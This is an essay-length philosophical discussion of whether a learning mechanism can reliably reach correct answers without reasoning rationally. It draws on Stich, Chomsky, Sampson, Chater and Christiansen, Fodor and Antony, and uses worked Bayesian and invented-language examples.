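# Must a Learning Mechanism Reason Rationally to Reach Correct Answers?

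## The comparison of learning to reasoning, and its two assumptions

Psychologists and philosophers often describe learning as a kind of reasoning, in which a learner gathers evidence, forms a hypothesis to explain it, and keeps or drops the hypothesis as more evidence comes in. Scientists do roughly this on purpose, but theorists have applied the same description to processes that nobody carries out on purpose, such as a small child's learning of a first language, or the way people see solid objects when only a pattern of light reaches the eye. In *Between Chomskian Rationalism and Popperian Empiricism*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (1979) pointed out that the description combines two claims, one about the process's inputs and outputs and the other about the quality of the steps in between. He argued that the first can be true when the second is false. A learner could then reach correct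 answers by steps that would be plainly irrational in a scientist. Whether that is possible, and whether it ever happens, matters to anyone deciding how far to trust a learner whose steps they cannot follow.

The standard example is language. A child hears a finite number of sentences and learns to produce and understand sentences she has never heard. The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that she has acquired a grammar, a finite set of rules that covers an unlimited number of sentences, and that she knows these rules tacitly, meaning she uses them without being able to state them. Like Chomsky, Stich treats whatever produces the grammar in the child as an input-output device. Its input is all of her experience that bears on learning the language, which Chomsky calls the primary linguistic data, and its output is the grammar. Stich had doubts about whether speakers know such rules, but he granted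 that they do in order to ask what sort of device could produce a grammar from this data.

### The rational scientist argument

In *Empiricism, Innateness, and Linguistic Universals*, Stich (1978) gave the name "rational scientist argument" to Chomsky's reasons for thinking that the device must be something special. In this argument, a competent investigator has every sentence that a particular child has heard, and nothing more. She may use any general method of inquiry, but she has no special knowledge of what human languages have in common. She must work out the grammar that the child will end up with. She might think of it by luck, but Chomsky argues that she could not be tolerably sure she had the right one, because indefinitely many grammars fit the sentences on her list but differ on other sentences.

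In *Innateness and Language*, Gabe Dupre goes through Chomsky's best-known example. English speakers turn "The man is tall" into "Is the man tall?" The rule might be to move the first "is" to the front, or to move the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give the same result for a sentence with only one "is", but different results for "The man who is tall is in the room". Moving the first "is" yields "Is the man who tall is in the room?", which no English speaker accepts. An investigator whose list held only short sentences could not tell the rules apart, and if she went by simplicity she might well choose the wrong one, since finding the first "is" takes no knowledge of clauses.

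Stich (1981), in *Can Popperians Learn to Talk?*, reduces the argument to an assumption and two premises, from which the conclusion follows quickly:

1. Someone who has learned a language tacitly knows its grammar. (This is the assumption.)
2. Given only the child's data, a rational scientist could not find a grammar roughly equivalent to that of the child's elders, except by accident. Two grammars are roughly equivalent if they cover largely the same sentences, whatever their rules.
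3. The child does end up with such a grammar.
4. The scientist can use every method of inference found in empiricist theories of mind, that is, theories on which people start life with only general-purpose ways of learning from experience.
5. So the child has information or methods that empiricist theories leave out.

The evidence for the child's success is good. *The Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Laurence and Margolis, 2001) cites the psychologist Karin Stromswold, who searched 66,000 utterances by fourteen children. She found no errors that would show them confusing auxiliary verbs (the "is" of "he is sleeping") with ordinary ones (the "is" of "he is sleepy"). The claim about the scientist's failure is easier to attack. Critics have replied that children hear more of the decisive sentences than Chomsky supposed, and that general methods of learning are more powerful than he allowed.

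Geoffrey Sampson, a linguist who had supported Chomsky and then changed sides, instead questioned whether children succeed. He asked how Stich knows that they get the right grammar. If a scientist cannot work out a speaker's grammar from this kind of evidence, then nobody can say that parent and child share one. Stich had two replies. First, linguists have evidence that children lack, because they can ask speakers whether an odd sentence sounds acceptable, time their responses and count their slips of the tongue. Second, one can discover that two grammars roughly agree without discovering what either of them is. Somebody who runs a few thousand varied sums through two pocket calculators and gets the same results from both has strong evidence that their programs produce equivalent outputs, even if she has no idea how either program works. This second reply seems right, and it is useful well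 beyond the dispute with Sampson because it means that people can check a learner's answers without knowing anything about its method.

Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that the child's learning device is not limited to the methods empiricists allow, not how the device works. The child might start with a library of complete grammars and a way of searching it, with rules for generating grammars, or with partial grammars whose details she fills in by ordinary learning. The argument also doesn't show that she reasons badly, because a child born with information the scientist lacks could still handle her evidence as carefully as any scientist.

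### The two assumptions at work

Stich called the comparison the metaphor of the rational agent. The first assumption is that the process takes in something like data and puts out something like a hypothesis. For this to have any content, the output must be able to be right or wrong, and it must depend on the input. The input need not be good evidence for the output, since that is a matter for the second assumption. The second assumption is that the steps in between resemble normative rules of inference, which are rules for how one ought to form or change beliefs on given evidence, such as "Discard any hypothesis that conflicts with what you have observed". Stich describes this resemblance only loosely, as "interestingly analogous".

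Chomsky's theory, as Stich reads it, makes both assumptions. The child's device can produce only certain kinds of grammar, and it may also rank them. The child then learns by going down the ranked list to the first grammar compatible with the sentences heard. No scientist could have inferred the list from the evidence, but testing the candidates in order against the data is a respectable procedure. However, the linguist Norbert Hornstein (2013), in *On playing nicely together*, points out that Chomsky has often suggested thinking of acquisition as growth and not as learning, in which case the comparison to reasoning would not apply.

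Sampson's rival theory makes the same two assumptions but builds much less into the learner. He modelled the child on the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science, in which researchers propose bold conjectures and try to refute them. In Stich's reconstruction, the learner has two main parts. A hypothesis generator produces a grammar, freely and perhaps at random; Sampson insists that nobody could specify in advance the range of grammars it might produce. A theory tester then compares the grammar with what the child hears. While the two are compatible, the child uses the grammar to speak and understand, and the testing continues. When they conflict, the tester removes the grammar and the generator produces another. Stich added a memory and a preliminary test, because otherwise the learner might replace a refuted grammar with one that earlier sentences had already ruled out. The tester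 can only restart the generator, not guide it.

A Popperian scientist could defend every step of this, but it does not explain why children succeed. At each stage, indefinitely many wrong grammars survive the test. A few lucky children would find the right one early, but most would move from one wrong grammar to the next. Sampson argued, following Herbert Simon, that whatever evolves gradually tends to have a hierarchical structure, as grammars do, but many wrong grammars are hierarchical too. Popper could accept the corresponding difficulty in science because he expected even the best theories to turn out false eventually, whereas children do get the right grammar. In a later attack on Steven Pinker's book *The Language Instinct*, Sampson still maintains that people learn language through a general capacity to formulate and test hypotheses.

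Stich suggested several repairs. The generator could offer a much narrower selection of grammars. The tester could reject grammars that the evidence makes implausible, as well as those it contradicts, and could send the generator some indication of what went wrong. The learner is still a reasoner with any of these changes. Stich's most radical suggestion was to drop the requirement that the learner reason rationally, and to use a tester whose rules no rational theorist would accept.

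Outside linguistics, the psychologist Richard Gregory (1972) applied the metaphor to vision in *Seeing as thinking*. Somebody who puts a book on a table cannot tell from the images in her eyes that the table is solid; she relies on her past experience of tables. People can also keep walking or driving, and even change course, during gaps in what they see. Gregory concluded that a percept is a hypothesis, which the brain builds from limited data and stored knowledge, and that brains need hypotheses for the same reasons that science does. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, who called perceptions "unconscious inferences".

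Illusions were Gregory's favourite evidence because a mistaken inference reveals the assumptions behind it. *Knowledge in perception and illusion* (Gregory, 1997) describes how people who look into the hollow side of a mask see an ordinary face bulging towards them, although the shading and the difference between the two eyes' views both indicate a hollow. Faces are very rarely hollow, so past experience overrides these cues, much as a sensible scientist might discount one anomalous measurement. But the illusion persists in viewers who know that the mask is hollow, whereas a rational agent who learned that fact would change her conclusion. Gregory's explanation is that perceptual and conceptual knowledge are largely separate, because perception has only a fraction of a second to work. This is plausible, but it means that the second assumption holds, at best, for the visual system alone and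 not for the person who is looking.

The second assumption presupposes the first, because there can be no steps from data to hypothesis without data and a hypothesis. A process can therefore satisfy both assumptions, only the first, or neither. A mechanic satisfies both if he hears a rattle, lists the parts that might cause it, and tightens them one at a time until the noise stops. A gambler who watches a roulette wheel come up black six times and concludes that red is due satisfies only the first. He has data and a hypothesis about the next spin, but no acceptable rule leads from one to the other, because the earlier spins of a fair wheel have no bearing on the next.

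The growth of teeth satisfies neither assumption. A child needs food to grow teeth, but the food is not evidence and the teeth are not hypotheses. Stich describes a theory of language on this model, in which the whole grammar is present at birth and "learning to speak" is just maturation. He calls the theory unquestionably false, because children acquire the language spoken around them, such as English or Chinese, whoever their parents are.

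Triggering is harder to classify. In triggering, an experience causes a change in the learner without the learner weighing it as evidence. Hornstein treats learning from a single example as the model case, and thinks that if children acquire their basic abilities mainly in this way, acquisition is not rational in any reasonable sense. The resulting grammar can still be right or wrong, so the first assumption may hold in a weak form, but the second does not.

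### Bayes' rule, priors and bias

The best-known normative rule of inference is Bayes' rule, and Hornstein saw the Bayesian models of the 2010s as the current form of the idea that acquisition is rational. For a hypothesis h and data d, the rule is:

P(h given d) = P(d given h) × P(h) ÷ P(d)

Bayesian updating changes the probability of each hypothesis in proportion to how well that hypothesis predicted the data. Suppose that a quarter of the passengers on a train come from the north and the rest from the south. Northerners use a certain dialect word in 8 conversations out of 10, southerners in 2 out of 10. A passenger overhears a stranger use the word. She multiplies 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20 for "north", and 0.75 by 0.2 to get 0.15 for "south". Their sum, 0.35, is P(d), so the probability that the stranger is a northerner is now 0.20 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.57. If the stranger uses the word again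 in a second, independent conversation, the probability rises to about 0.84.

The 0.25 at the start is the prior, the probability she gave to the hypothesis before she had the data. Here it comes from the passenger list. Usually there is no such source, and Bayesians disagree about what makes one prior better than another. The choice of prior matters a great deal for grammar, because if two hypotheses predict the data equally well, updating multiplies both by the same factor and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. A million sentences that both question-forming rules predict equally well would not shift the odds between them. A Bayesian scientist therefore has the same difficulty as any other in finding the right grammar, unless her prior happens to favour it or the competing grammars differ in how probable they make the sentences she has.

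The same arithmetic weakens the case for triggering. If an observation has zero probability under every hypothesis but one, a learner following Bayes' rule will accept the remaining hypothesis after that single observation. Fast learning may show only that the learner had few hypotheses to choose from.

A prior is one kind of inductive bias, meaning anything that makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well. Chomsky's ranked list is an inductive bias, and so is any limit on what a hypothesis generator can produce. A learner needs some inductive bias to go beyond its data.

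Coherence is a weaker requirement. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents as constraints on rational degrees of belief. A passenger who gave 0.6 to both "north" and "south" would break these laws, but one who started with a prior of 0.001 for "north" for no reason would not. After hearing the dialect word once, she would correctly update to about 0.004 and still believe that the stranger is almost certainly a southerner.

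### Correct, reliable, rational

Reliability is the share of correct outputs that a process gives over a stated range of cases. The range must be stated because the same process can be reliable in one setting and fail in another. For example, seeing faces as convex is reliable in the street but would fail every time in a room full of hollow masks. The philosopher Alvin Goldman made reliability central to the theory of knowledge in 1979. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, his key idea was that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the mental processes that cause it.

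A correct answer does not show that the process that gave it is reliable, and a reliable process does not necessarily take rational steps. A gambler who bets on red may win, though the method is unreliable. The passenger who puts 0.84 on "north" has reasoned without fault, but in about 16 of every 100 such cases the stranger will be a southerner. Sampson's learner follows Popper's rules exactly and would hardly ever find the right grammar, so acceptable steps do not guarantee reliability either.

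Each case also requires different evidence. One can check a single answer against the facts, but judging reliability takes many answers, fairly sampled from the range. Neither requires looking inside the calculator. Judging whether a process is rational requires knowing something about its steps, and nobody had that knowledge about the child when Chomsky, Sampson and Stich were arguing. They knew only that she was reliable. Stich thought this left open whether her steps were rational, whereas the philosopher Jerry Fodor took learning to be, by its nature, the testing of hypotheses against evidence.

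## The case that a mechanism can be right without being rational

Stich made his case for separability in about a page at the end of his 1979 paper. One can set it out in six steps:

1. The first assumption concerns only a process's input and output. It does not restrict the steps in between.
2. Those steps could therefore break every acceptable rule of inference.
3. From the point of view of natural selection, what matters about a language-learning device is that it generally gets the right answer. How it does so matters much less.
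4. In language, the right answer is the grammar that the learner's elders tacitly know.
5. The elders were once children with the same kind of device, and they heard similar sentences. If the device's steps are irrational, they were equally irrational in the elders, and they led to the same grammar.
6. So a child could reliably learn the right grammar by irrational steps.

The first two steps are enough to establish separability, which is only a claim about what is possible. The other four explain why such a device might exist and why it would work. Stich gave no evidence that children have one.

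He described two ways the device might be irrational. It might favour a whole category of grammars because of evidence irrelevant to the choice between them. Or it might treat evidence as support for a grammar when a rational theorist would treat it as a reason to reject that grammar.

The argument depends mainly on step 4. A child who speaks as everyone around her speaks has made no mistake, whereas a physicist's theory can be wrong even if all her colleagues accept it. The philosopher W. V. Quine had called language learning "a put-up job" in his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969), and Stich borrowed the phrase. The people who set the standard reached it with the same tendencies the child has, so those tendencies help her meet it.

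### Two grammars that fit the same sentences

An invented language illustrates how much a shared bias can do. Its speakers turn a statement into a question by adding the word "ka". In every question one child has heard, the verb is the second word and "ka" comes straight after it. Her elders may be putting "ka" after the verb or after the second word. The two rules give different results only in longer questions, where the verb comes later, and she hasn't heard any of those.

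Suppose she gives each rule a prior of 0.5. Both rules predict what she has heard equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities unchanged. When she first has to ask a longer question, she can only guess, and she has a 50% chance of matching her elders. If the sentences she hears leave ten such points open, her chance of matching them on all ten is about one in a thousand.

Now suppose her learning device uses the sound of the word for "water" as evidence about grammar. She adopts the verb rule if the word begins with a vowel and the second-word rule if it begins with a consonant. No linguist would accept this inference, because the sound of that word has no bearing on where "ka" goes. In this language the word begins with a vowel, so the child adopts the verb rule. Her elders had the same device and heard the same word as children, so they adopted the verb rule too, and she matches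 them every time. With nine more biases of this kind, she would match them on all ten points.

The bias need not be quite uniform. If each person follows the cue nine times out of ten, any two people will agree in 82 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). In a village of learners with no bias, any two would agree only half the time, and the next generation would have no common rule to learn.

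Counting evidence the wrong way round is less likely to work than Stich's brief mention of it suggests. Suppose that the child does hear some of the longer questions, and that each one that fits the verb rule pushes her towards the second-word rule. Elders who use the verb rule will then bring up children who use the second-word rule, and the grandchildren will go back to the verb rule, so no generation will match its parents. A reversed standard can produce agreement only if it concerns something that stays the same whichever rule the elders use, such as how complicated each rule is. Scientists count needless complexity against a hypothesis, but if everybody in the village preferred the more complicated of two rules, they would all settle on the same one.

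English questions may come close to this, since children choose what looks like the less simple of the two rules for moving "is". Stich points out that the scientist's standards of simplicity, even if excellent, help her only if the child's device prefers the grammars she would call simple, and he sees no evidence or argument that it does.

Ramsey and Stich (1990), in *Connectionism and Three Levels of Nativism*, add a rule to the rational scientist argument that the scientist may not learn the language herself. There is no reason to think she couldn't, since she is a normal human being and has the data that normally suffice. But learning it would give her a speaker's intuitions about new sentences, which the child doesn't have at the start. So the same woman could fail at the task by reasoning about it and succeed by picking the language up.

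If a scientist cannot work out from the data the grammar she learned as a child, that does not prove that her learning device is irrational, since the device might contain good information that she cannot consult when doing science. Ramsey and Stich conclude only that the device must be strongly biased, because many grammars fit the data. This view, which they call minimal nativism, leaves open whether the bias comes from a stored library of grammars or from something as simple as a response to the word for "water".

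### When the success disappears

The child's perfect record depends on who her elders are. Suppose she grew up in another village, where the word for "water" also begins with a vowel but the vowel biases people toward the second-word rule instead. She would still adopt the verb rule, so she would never match them. An even-handed learner would match them half the time, as before.

Human children do not seem to have this problem. They learn the language spoken around them whoever their parents are, which is one reason Ramsey and Stich think the innate learning device is much the same in everyone. If they are right, the inhabitants of the second village would have to be another species.

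The child's bias doesn't help her when the answer is a fact of nature. Suppose that in every valley either the red berries or the white ones are poisonous, with an equal chance of each, and that the vowel in "water" makes her suspect the red ones. Her elders suspect them too, but this doesn't make the red berries poisonous. Over many valleys she will be right half the time, the same as an unbiased learner who guesses. In the valleys where she is wrong, everybody she could ask is wrong as well.

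She falls behind as soon as there is real evidence. Suppose somebody eats one of the two kinds, picked at random, and falls ill. Poisonous berries make 8 people in 10 ill, and 1 in 10 of those who eat the safe kind fall ill for some other reason. An even-handed learner now gives a probability of 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89, that this person ate the poisonous kind. A learner who acts on that will be right in 89 percent of such valleys, while the child who still goes by the word for "water" will be right in 50 percent.

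In *Language Acquisition Meets Language Evolution*, the psychologists Nick Chater and Morten Christiansen (2010) call learning C-induction when the learner is trying to coordinate with other people, and N-induction when she is trying to find out how the natural world works. Catching a ball takes N-induction, because the child has to get the physics right whatever anyone else thinks. Nodding takes C-induction, because she has to do what the people around her do, and in Greece a nod means "no". Sloutsky (2010) writes in *Mechanisms of Cognitive Development*, which introduced their paper, that in C-induction learners simply have to make the same guesses as everyone else.

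Chater and Christiansen argue that C-induction is far easier. If some natural process produces the numbers 1, 2, 3, nobody can tell what comes next. The sequence might repeat, get stuck at 3 or go on to 5. But if the task is to predict what other people would say comes next, the answer is obviously 4. They also cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to choose a time and place to meet someone in New York without conferring. Many chose noon at Grand Central Station. Somebody who gave equal weight to every street corner and every minute of the day would almost never meet anyone.

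The example shows that people can coordinate without reasoning about what others find obvious. Someone who chooses Grand Central merely because it occurs to her first will succeed as long as it also occurs first to the other person. A rational player could make the same choice because she knows what other people find obvious, so the example doesn't show that irrational steps are needed, or even that anyone takes them.

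### Where the elders' grammar came from

Stich takes the elders' grammar as given and attributes the device that can find it to natural selection. Chater and Christiansen think that selection could not have built a device with biases specific to the arbitrary features of grammar, because languages change much faster than genes. A gene that made one convention easy to learn would not have time to spread before people moved on to another. In simulations they ran with a colleague, arbitrary features did not become genetically fixed even when the simulated languages changed fairly slowly. Real languages can appear very fast. For example, deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language within three decades.

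They therefore reverse the explanation and argue that languages adapted to biases people already had from perception, memory and thought. Forms that were hard to learn or use died out, leaving the ones that learners tended to guess anyway. Stich's argument still works after this correction and is arguably stronger, because it now requires only that past learners shared the device's biases, not that selection tuned the device to grammar.

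Chater and Christiansen's main example is the English rule for "him" and "himself". In "John saw him", the word "him" cannot refer to John. Linguists have often thought the general rules behind this restriction too complex and arbitrary for a child to learn from what she hears. Drawing on earlier work in linguistics, Chater and Christiansen suggest that the rules grew out of ordinary habits. Listeners connect "himself" to an available noun as soon as they can, and a speaker who says "him" where the more informative "himself" was possible presumably means somebody else. A child with the same habits will find these rules easy to learn, but she might find the rules of a language invented by intelligent aliens extraordinarily hard.

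However, these habits are not irrational, since it is quite sensible to resolve an ambiguity quickly and to assume that speakers are being helpful. The example is good evidence that shared biases matter, but little evidence that children's biases are ones a theorist would condemn. Stich has shown that such biases would do no harm in C-induction, but he has not shown that they exist.

In N-induction, a bias has to fit the facts, however many people share it. Natural selection can produce such a fit if the facts stay the same for long enough. Chater and Christiansen point out that the regularities in what animals see have changed very little over tens or hundreds of millions of years. Quine gave the same explanation for people's sense of which things are alike. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he calls this sense "presumably an evolutionary product of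 natural selection" insofar as it fits the regularities of nature and lets simple predictions succeed.

Evolution can also produce correct beliefs without rational reasoning. If only the berry-eaters who distrusted red berries had survived, their descendants might share that distrust without any evidence, and they might be right. Many Bayesians would reply that such a bias is only a prior. Either way, its success depends on red berries remaining the dangerous ones. Agreement among learners who share a bias also loses its value as evidence, because they will share its errors. The same may be true of AI models with similar training.

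Chater and Christiansen say that most of what children learn involves both matching other people and being right about the world. A child who learns to call a berry poisonous needs to use the same word as her elders, and it doesn't matter how she arrives at it. She also needs to know which berries make people ill, and her elders can be wrong about that.

### Success and truth

The third step of the argument, that selection rewards right answers, looks less secure in light of Stich's own later work. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985) and his book *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), he attacked the idea that evolution must have made people rational. He found an outline of an argument that selection favours rational inference in the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and he rejected both its premises. The first premise is that selection favours ways of inferring that generally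 yield true beliefs, because animals with mostly true beliefs cope better. The second is that such ways of inferring are rational.

He cited experiments on rats as evidence against the premise about true beliefs. The psychologist John Garcia and his co-workers gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour, and then enough radiation to make them ill. After a single episode, the rats avoided anything with that flavour. Other laboratories found the same effect even when the radiation came up to twelve hours after the meal. The rats did not learn to avoid the cage in which they had eaten, or food pellets of an unusual size. If they had eaten two foods before they fell ill, they were more likely to avoid the less familiar one than the more recent one.

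In the laboratory, the rats were wrong about the food every time. Stich suspected that they are usually wrong in the wild too, because rats, like people, catch many illnesses that have nothing to do with distinctive-tasting food. He knew of no figures on this, but he argued that a biologist would not be surprised if most of these aversions were mistaken, because avoiding a safe food is often less harmful than eating a poisonous one.

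Suppose, using invented numbers, that the food caused the illness in 20 cases out of 100. A rat that gives up a harmless food loses 1 unit in missed meals, and a rat that eats a poisonous food again loses 50. If 100 rats all avoid the food, 80 of them are wrong and they lose 80 units in total. If they all keep eating it, only 20 are wrong, but they lose 1,000 units. With these losses, avoidance is the better policy whenever the food is the cause in more than 1 case out of 51. Selection could therefore favour a rule that is wrong about 98 percent of the time.

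But a rational rat would also avoid the food. She could believe it was probably harmless and still decide the risk was not worth taking. So the example shows more clearly that selection can depart from truth than that it can depart from rationality. Stich considered a related objection, that an aversion is not a belief. He replied that selection could just as well produce rules of inference that are usually wrong but right when it matters most. His reply is convincing for an animal that cannot hold beliefs with varying degrees of confidence. If it can only treat a food as safe or dangerous, the rule that serves it best may well give it mostly false beliefs.

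Selection does not always reward right answers, so the third step is too strong as a general claim about minds, but it is still reasonable for language. A child benefits from her grammar because it matches other people's, which lets them understand each other. If she picks the wrong one of two rules, she will probably lose about as much whichever rule it is. Neither mistake is like eating the poisonous meal, which is much worse than the opposite mistake.

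Stich's objection to the other premise, that reliable ways of inferring are rational, is that a method can work in its usual environment and fail outside it. One species of toad can learn from a single trial not to eat a certain noxious millipede, but if somebody rolls small metal pellets past it, it will eat them until it is full. The pellets are bland, and the toad's method of sorting food generally works on the things that toads encounter. Stich was inclined to say that the method is still inappropriate for pellets, although he sympathised with anyone unsure what counts as rational for a toad.

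Stich therefore added a human case. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross describe a tendency to assume that causes resemble their effects, and they think it explains two remedies of the Azande people of central Africa. One remedy treats ringworm with fowl excrement, which looks similar, and the other treats epilepsy with the burnt skull of a red bush-monkey, because the monkey's jerky movements resemble a seizure. Stich grants that relying on resemblance may have served hunter-gatherers well, but he thinks it is clearly out of place in medicine.

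These cases show only that a method's reliability depends on the setting, which is a weaker claim than that a method can be reliable and irrational in the same setting. Stich recognized the difference. He read Goldman as holding that a method is entirely appropriate wherever it generally gives the right answer, and said he was less confident of this himself. The "water" child is a better test because she is right every time in her own village. If it is still irrational for her to infer a rule of grammar from the sound of an unrelated word, then her method is both reliable and irrational in that village. A strict reliabilist would have to say that her inference is fine there.

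### Following rules that work

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume offers a way to accept such methods without calling them rational. He argued that nobody can justify the expectation that the future will resemble the past. Citing its past success assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is what needs justifying. People form expectations anyway, through what Hume called custom, a habit that repeated experience strengthens and that people share with other animals. Hume continued to rely on custom and thought everyone else would too.

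Many simple rules of this kind work well enough. An animal that looks for food in two places might return to a place where it has just found some and switch whenever it finds nothing. If the food is always in the same place, the animal makes at most one mistake. Over ten searches it will succeed 95 percent of the time on average, since its first guess is right half the time. But if the food moves at random from day to day and is in one place 80 percent of the time, the same rule succeeds on only 68 percent of days in the long run, while always going to that place would succeed on 80 percent. The animal can't tell from the rule which situation it is in. It could find out by trying several rules and keeping the one that had worked best, although Hume's problem applies to that policy too.

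Hume's doubt goes deeper than Stich's, because Stich's imagined device breaks rules that scientists accept, while Hume denied that even those rules have any ultimate justification. If Hume is right, the careful scientist and the "water" child both rely on methods they cannot fully justify. But the scientist's methods, unlike the child's cue, let new evidence correct her about the berries. One can therefore prefer the scientist's rules for learning about nature because they have worked better there, without claiming that reason guarantees them.

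Trask's *The unreasonable effectiveness of irrational intelligence* makes a popular version of this argument by comparing AI to religious customs. Jewish people washed their hands before meals long before anyone knew about germs, and Trask says that those who did so tended to fare better. On this view, a neural network learns in the same way, because training keeps whatever reduces its errors and nobody has to prove anything. This fairly describes how a network gets its settings, but it leaves open whether the trained network reaches its answers by steps that resemble reasoning.

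The comparison with custom also needs more care than Trask gives it. The Azande remedies were customs too, and a useless treatment for ringworm can last for generations if people recover anyway, whereas dirty hands can kill. A custom's survival is evidence that it works only if people who followed a worse one would have died or noticed that it didn't work as well.

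## The case that successful learning must be rational

People naturally suspect that a process that keeps getting things right is doing something rational, even if nobody can see what. Fodor thought that learning was rational by nature, so a device like the "water" child's might put a grammar into her head, but she would not have learned it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no mind can reach true beliefs without at least partly following Bayes' rule. Statisticians and philosophers have also proved that learners who break certain rules could have done better whatever the world was like. Each argument is partly right, but none shows that the "water" child is impossible.

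### Learning and a blow to the head

Fodor's case concerns concepts. To have the concept DOORKNOB (philosophers often write concepts in capitals) is, for him, to be able to think about doorknobs as doorknobs. At a symposium whose transcript is the Cognitive Science Society's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), he gave a short argument that nobody ever learns a concept. Applied to doorknobs, it runs as follows:

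1. Learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about what it applies to and confirming that hypothesis by experience.
2. Someone who tests the hypothesis that a concept applies to doorknobs must be able to think about doorknobs.
3. Anyone who can think about doorknobs already has the concept DOORKNOB.
4. So nobody can learn a concept that she does not already have.

In 1975 Fodor concluded from an argument of this kind that nearly all everyday concepts are innate. He later claimed only that people acquire concepts without learning them. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, quote a contrast he drew in his last book on the subject. In learning, experience gives the learner evidence for what she ends up with, which makes learning a rational process. A person might also get a concept from surgery, a pill or a blow to the head, but then the experience is only a cause. Louise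 Antony (2020), in *Not rational, but not brutely causal either*, calls the two kinds of process rational-causal and brute-causal, and notes that Fodor's opponents have mostly accepted the division too. If the division covers every case, a learning device that does not reason is brute-causal, like the blow to the head.

Fodor himself raised a puzzle that follows from this division. If people get concepts by brute causes, why do they get DOORKNOB from doorknobs and not from pickles? Stainton and Viger (2000) compare concepts with antibodies. A person can get an antibody to a bacterium by catching the bacterium, but also from her mother's milk or an injection, whereas nobody gets the concept of a carburettor from milk. The hypothesis-testing view avoids the puzzle, because doorknobs are a good source of evidence about doorknobs, but Fodor had given up that explanation.

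His 1998 answer had more to do with what doorknobs are than with how minds work. He proposed that to be a doorknob is to be the kind of thing whose typical examples give human beings the concept DOORKNOB, so it is no surprise that people get the concept from doorknobs. He didn't extend this to gold or viruses, whose nature doesn't depend on how people react to them. In 2008 he added that people first learn a stereotype of doorknobs, a statistical summary of the ones they have met, and that the brain then produces the concept from the stereotype without any inference.

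This explains little, because it makes the link between doorknobs and the concept true by definition and leaves open how a brain comes to react to doorknobs in the right way. Stainton and Viger also notice that when Fodor describes the process, he writes of minds that "generalize" and make "inductions", terms from the theory he had rejected. Margolis and Laurence point out that if all learning is hypothesis testing, and testing a hypothesis about something requires already having it in mind, then nobody can learn a stereotype either. They add that many concepts depend on a person's culture. People saw rocks fall for thousands of years without having Newton's concept of gravity, and Catholics get the concept of purgatory from books and sermons because they can't observe it. A process that took no account of what the sermons meant could hardly produce that concept.

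### Neither reasoning nor luck

Antony agrees with Fodor that acquiring a basic concept from experience cannot be a rational-causal process, but she denies that it must be a brute-causal one. She imagines someone wheeling a small cart with a very sensitive thermometer across a tree stump. The dark and light rings differ slightly in temperature, and a register on the cart clicks at every other temperature change. When the cart reaches the centre, the register shows the tree's age.

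Antony defines a rational-causal process as one in which each stage corresponds to a premise or conclusion of a good inference, and the physical features that drive the process correspond to whatever makes the inference good. The cart does not reason, because none of its states corresponds to a premise such as "trees grow one ring a year". But its right answer is no accident, because the cart responds to the stump's rings, which carry the information. A description of the rings would be good evidence for the number on the register. Antony calls processes like this intelligible-causal.

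She applies the idea to a toddler who bumps his head and acquires the concept BUMP. He might acquire it because he felt the bump. Or the jolt might happen to rearrange his brain so that he has the concept, when it could just as easily have given him DOORKNOB. Both cases have the same cause and result, but only the first is intelligible.

The inventor in Antony's example built the cart to exploit the link between rings and age, but Antony holds that such processes also arise naturally, and natural selection could produce them. If she is right, Fodor's division leaves out the most interesting cases. The cart also supports Stich's view, because it is reliable without taking any rational steps. But it is a less extreme case than the "water" child, who breaks rules of inference that the cart doesn't use.

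Hornstein keeps to the two-way division. He writes in *On playing nicely together* that if children acquire language by growth, they respond to their surroundings as much as any learner does, but the response is brute causal. He considers whether acquisition works this way a subtle empirical question. A reader objected that he was conflating the contrast between brute causal and other processes with the contrast between slow and fast ones. A kidney grows slowly and learning from a single example is fast, so, the reader argued, speed cannot show which processes are brute. Hornstein accepted that the two contrasts were different.

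The doorknob puzzle is more of a problem for him. Teeth do not come to resemble the food that nourished them, but if grammar grows, it grows to match what the child hears. Calling the process brute does not explain the match. Antony's category fits better, since the child's device might respond directly to features of speech that carry information about the grammar, without weighing anything as evidence.

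### A discovery or a definition?

Fodor's claim that learning is hypothesis testing could be a finding about minds or a decision about how to use the word "learning". The symposium gives a good idea of which it is. Stephen Laurence described a way someone might acquire the concept DOG. She notices how dogs look and move, and forms a new mental symbol that becomes active when she meets something similar. She also assumes that animals of one kind share a hidden nature, so she stops applying the symbol to something that looked like a dog if it turns out to be a cat. She never tests a hypothesis about what the symbol applies to.

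Fodor replied that she would have the concept but would not have learned it. Suppose people were built so that studying hydrodynamics made the concept DOG pop into their heads. They would have learned some hydrodynamics, but nobody would say they had learned DOG. Learning, he argued, requires experiences that are evidence for the result. Laurence said Fodor could define learning as hypothesis testing if he liked, but that this would be a "verbal quibble". Fodor answered that this is "what everyone has always meant" by learning.

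That claim is about the meaning of the word "learning", and it is probably false. Margolis and Laurence point out that people learn a phone number by repeating it, not by guessing it and then looking for evidence that they guessed correctly. Someone who has only ever seen white swans can acquire the concept BLACK SWAN by seeing a black one. The hydrodynamics example doesn't help Fodor, since it shows only that some odd ways of acquiring a concept are not learning. The woman who gets DOG from dogs is using relevant information, gathered through abilities whose function is to collect it.

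Fodor sometimes defended his claim by widening it. The psychologist Jean Mandler told the symposium that newborn babies cannot test hypotheses because they have no concepts to state them in. She thinks they start by noticing a few kinds of movement and spatial relation, and redescribe what they see in those terms. On her account, they first understand an animal just as something that starts moving by itself and reacts to other things from a distance. Fodor replied that every account of how thought goes beyond the data is an account of hypothesis testing, whether or not its author realises it. Mandler said he could call one step in her theory hypothesis testing if he wanted.

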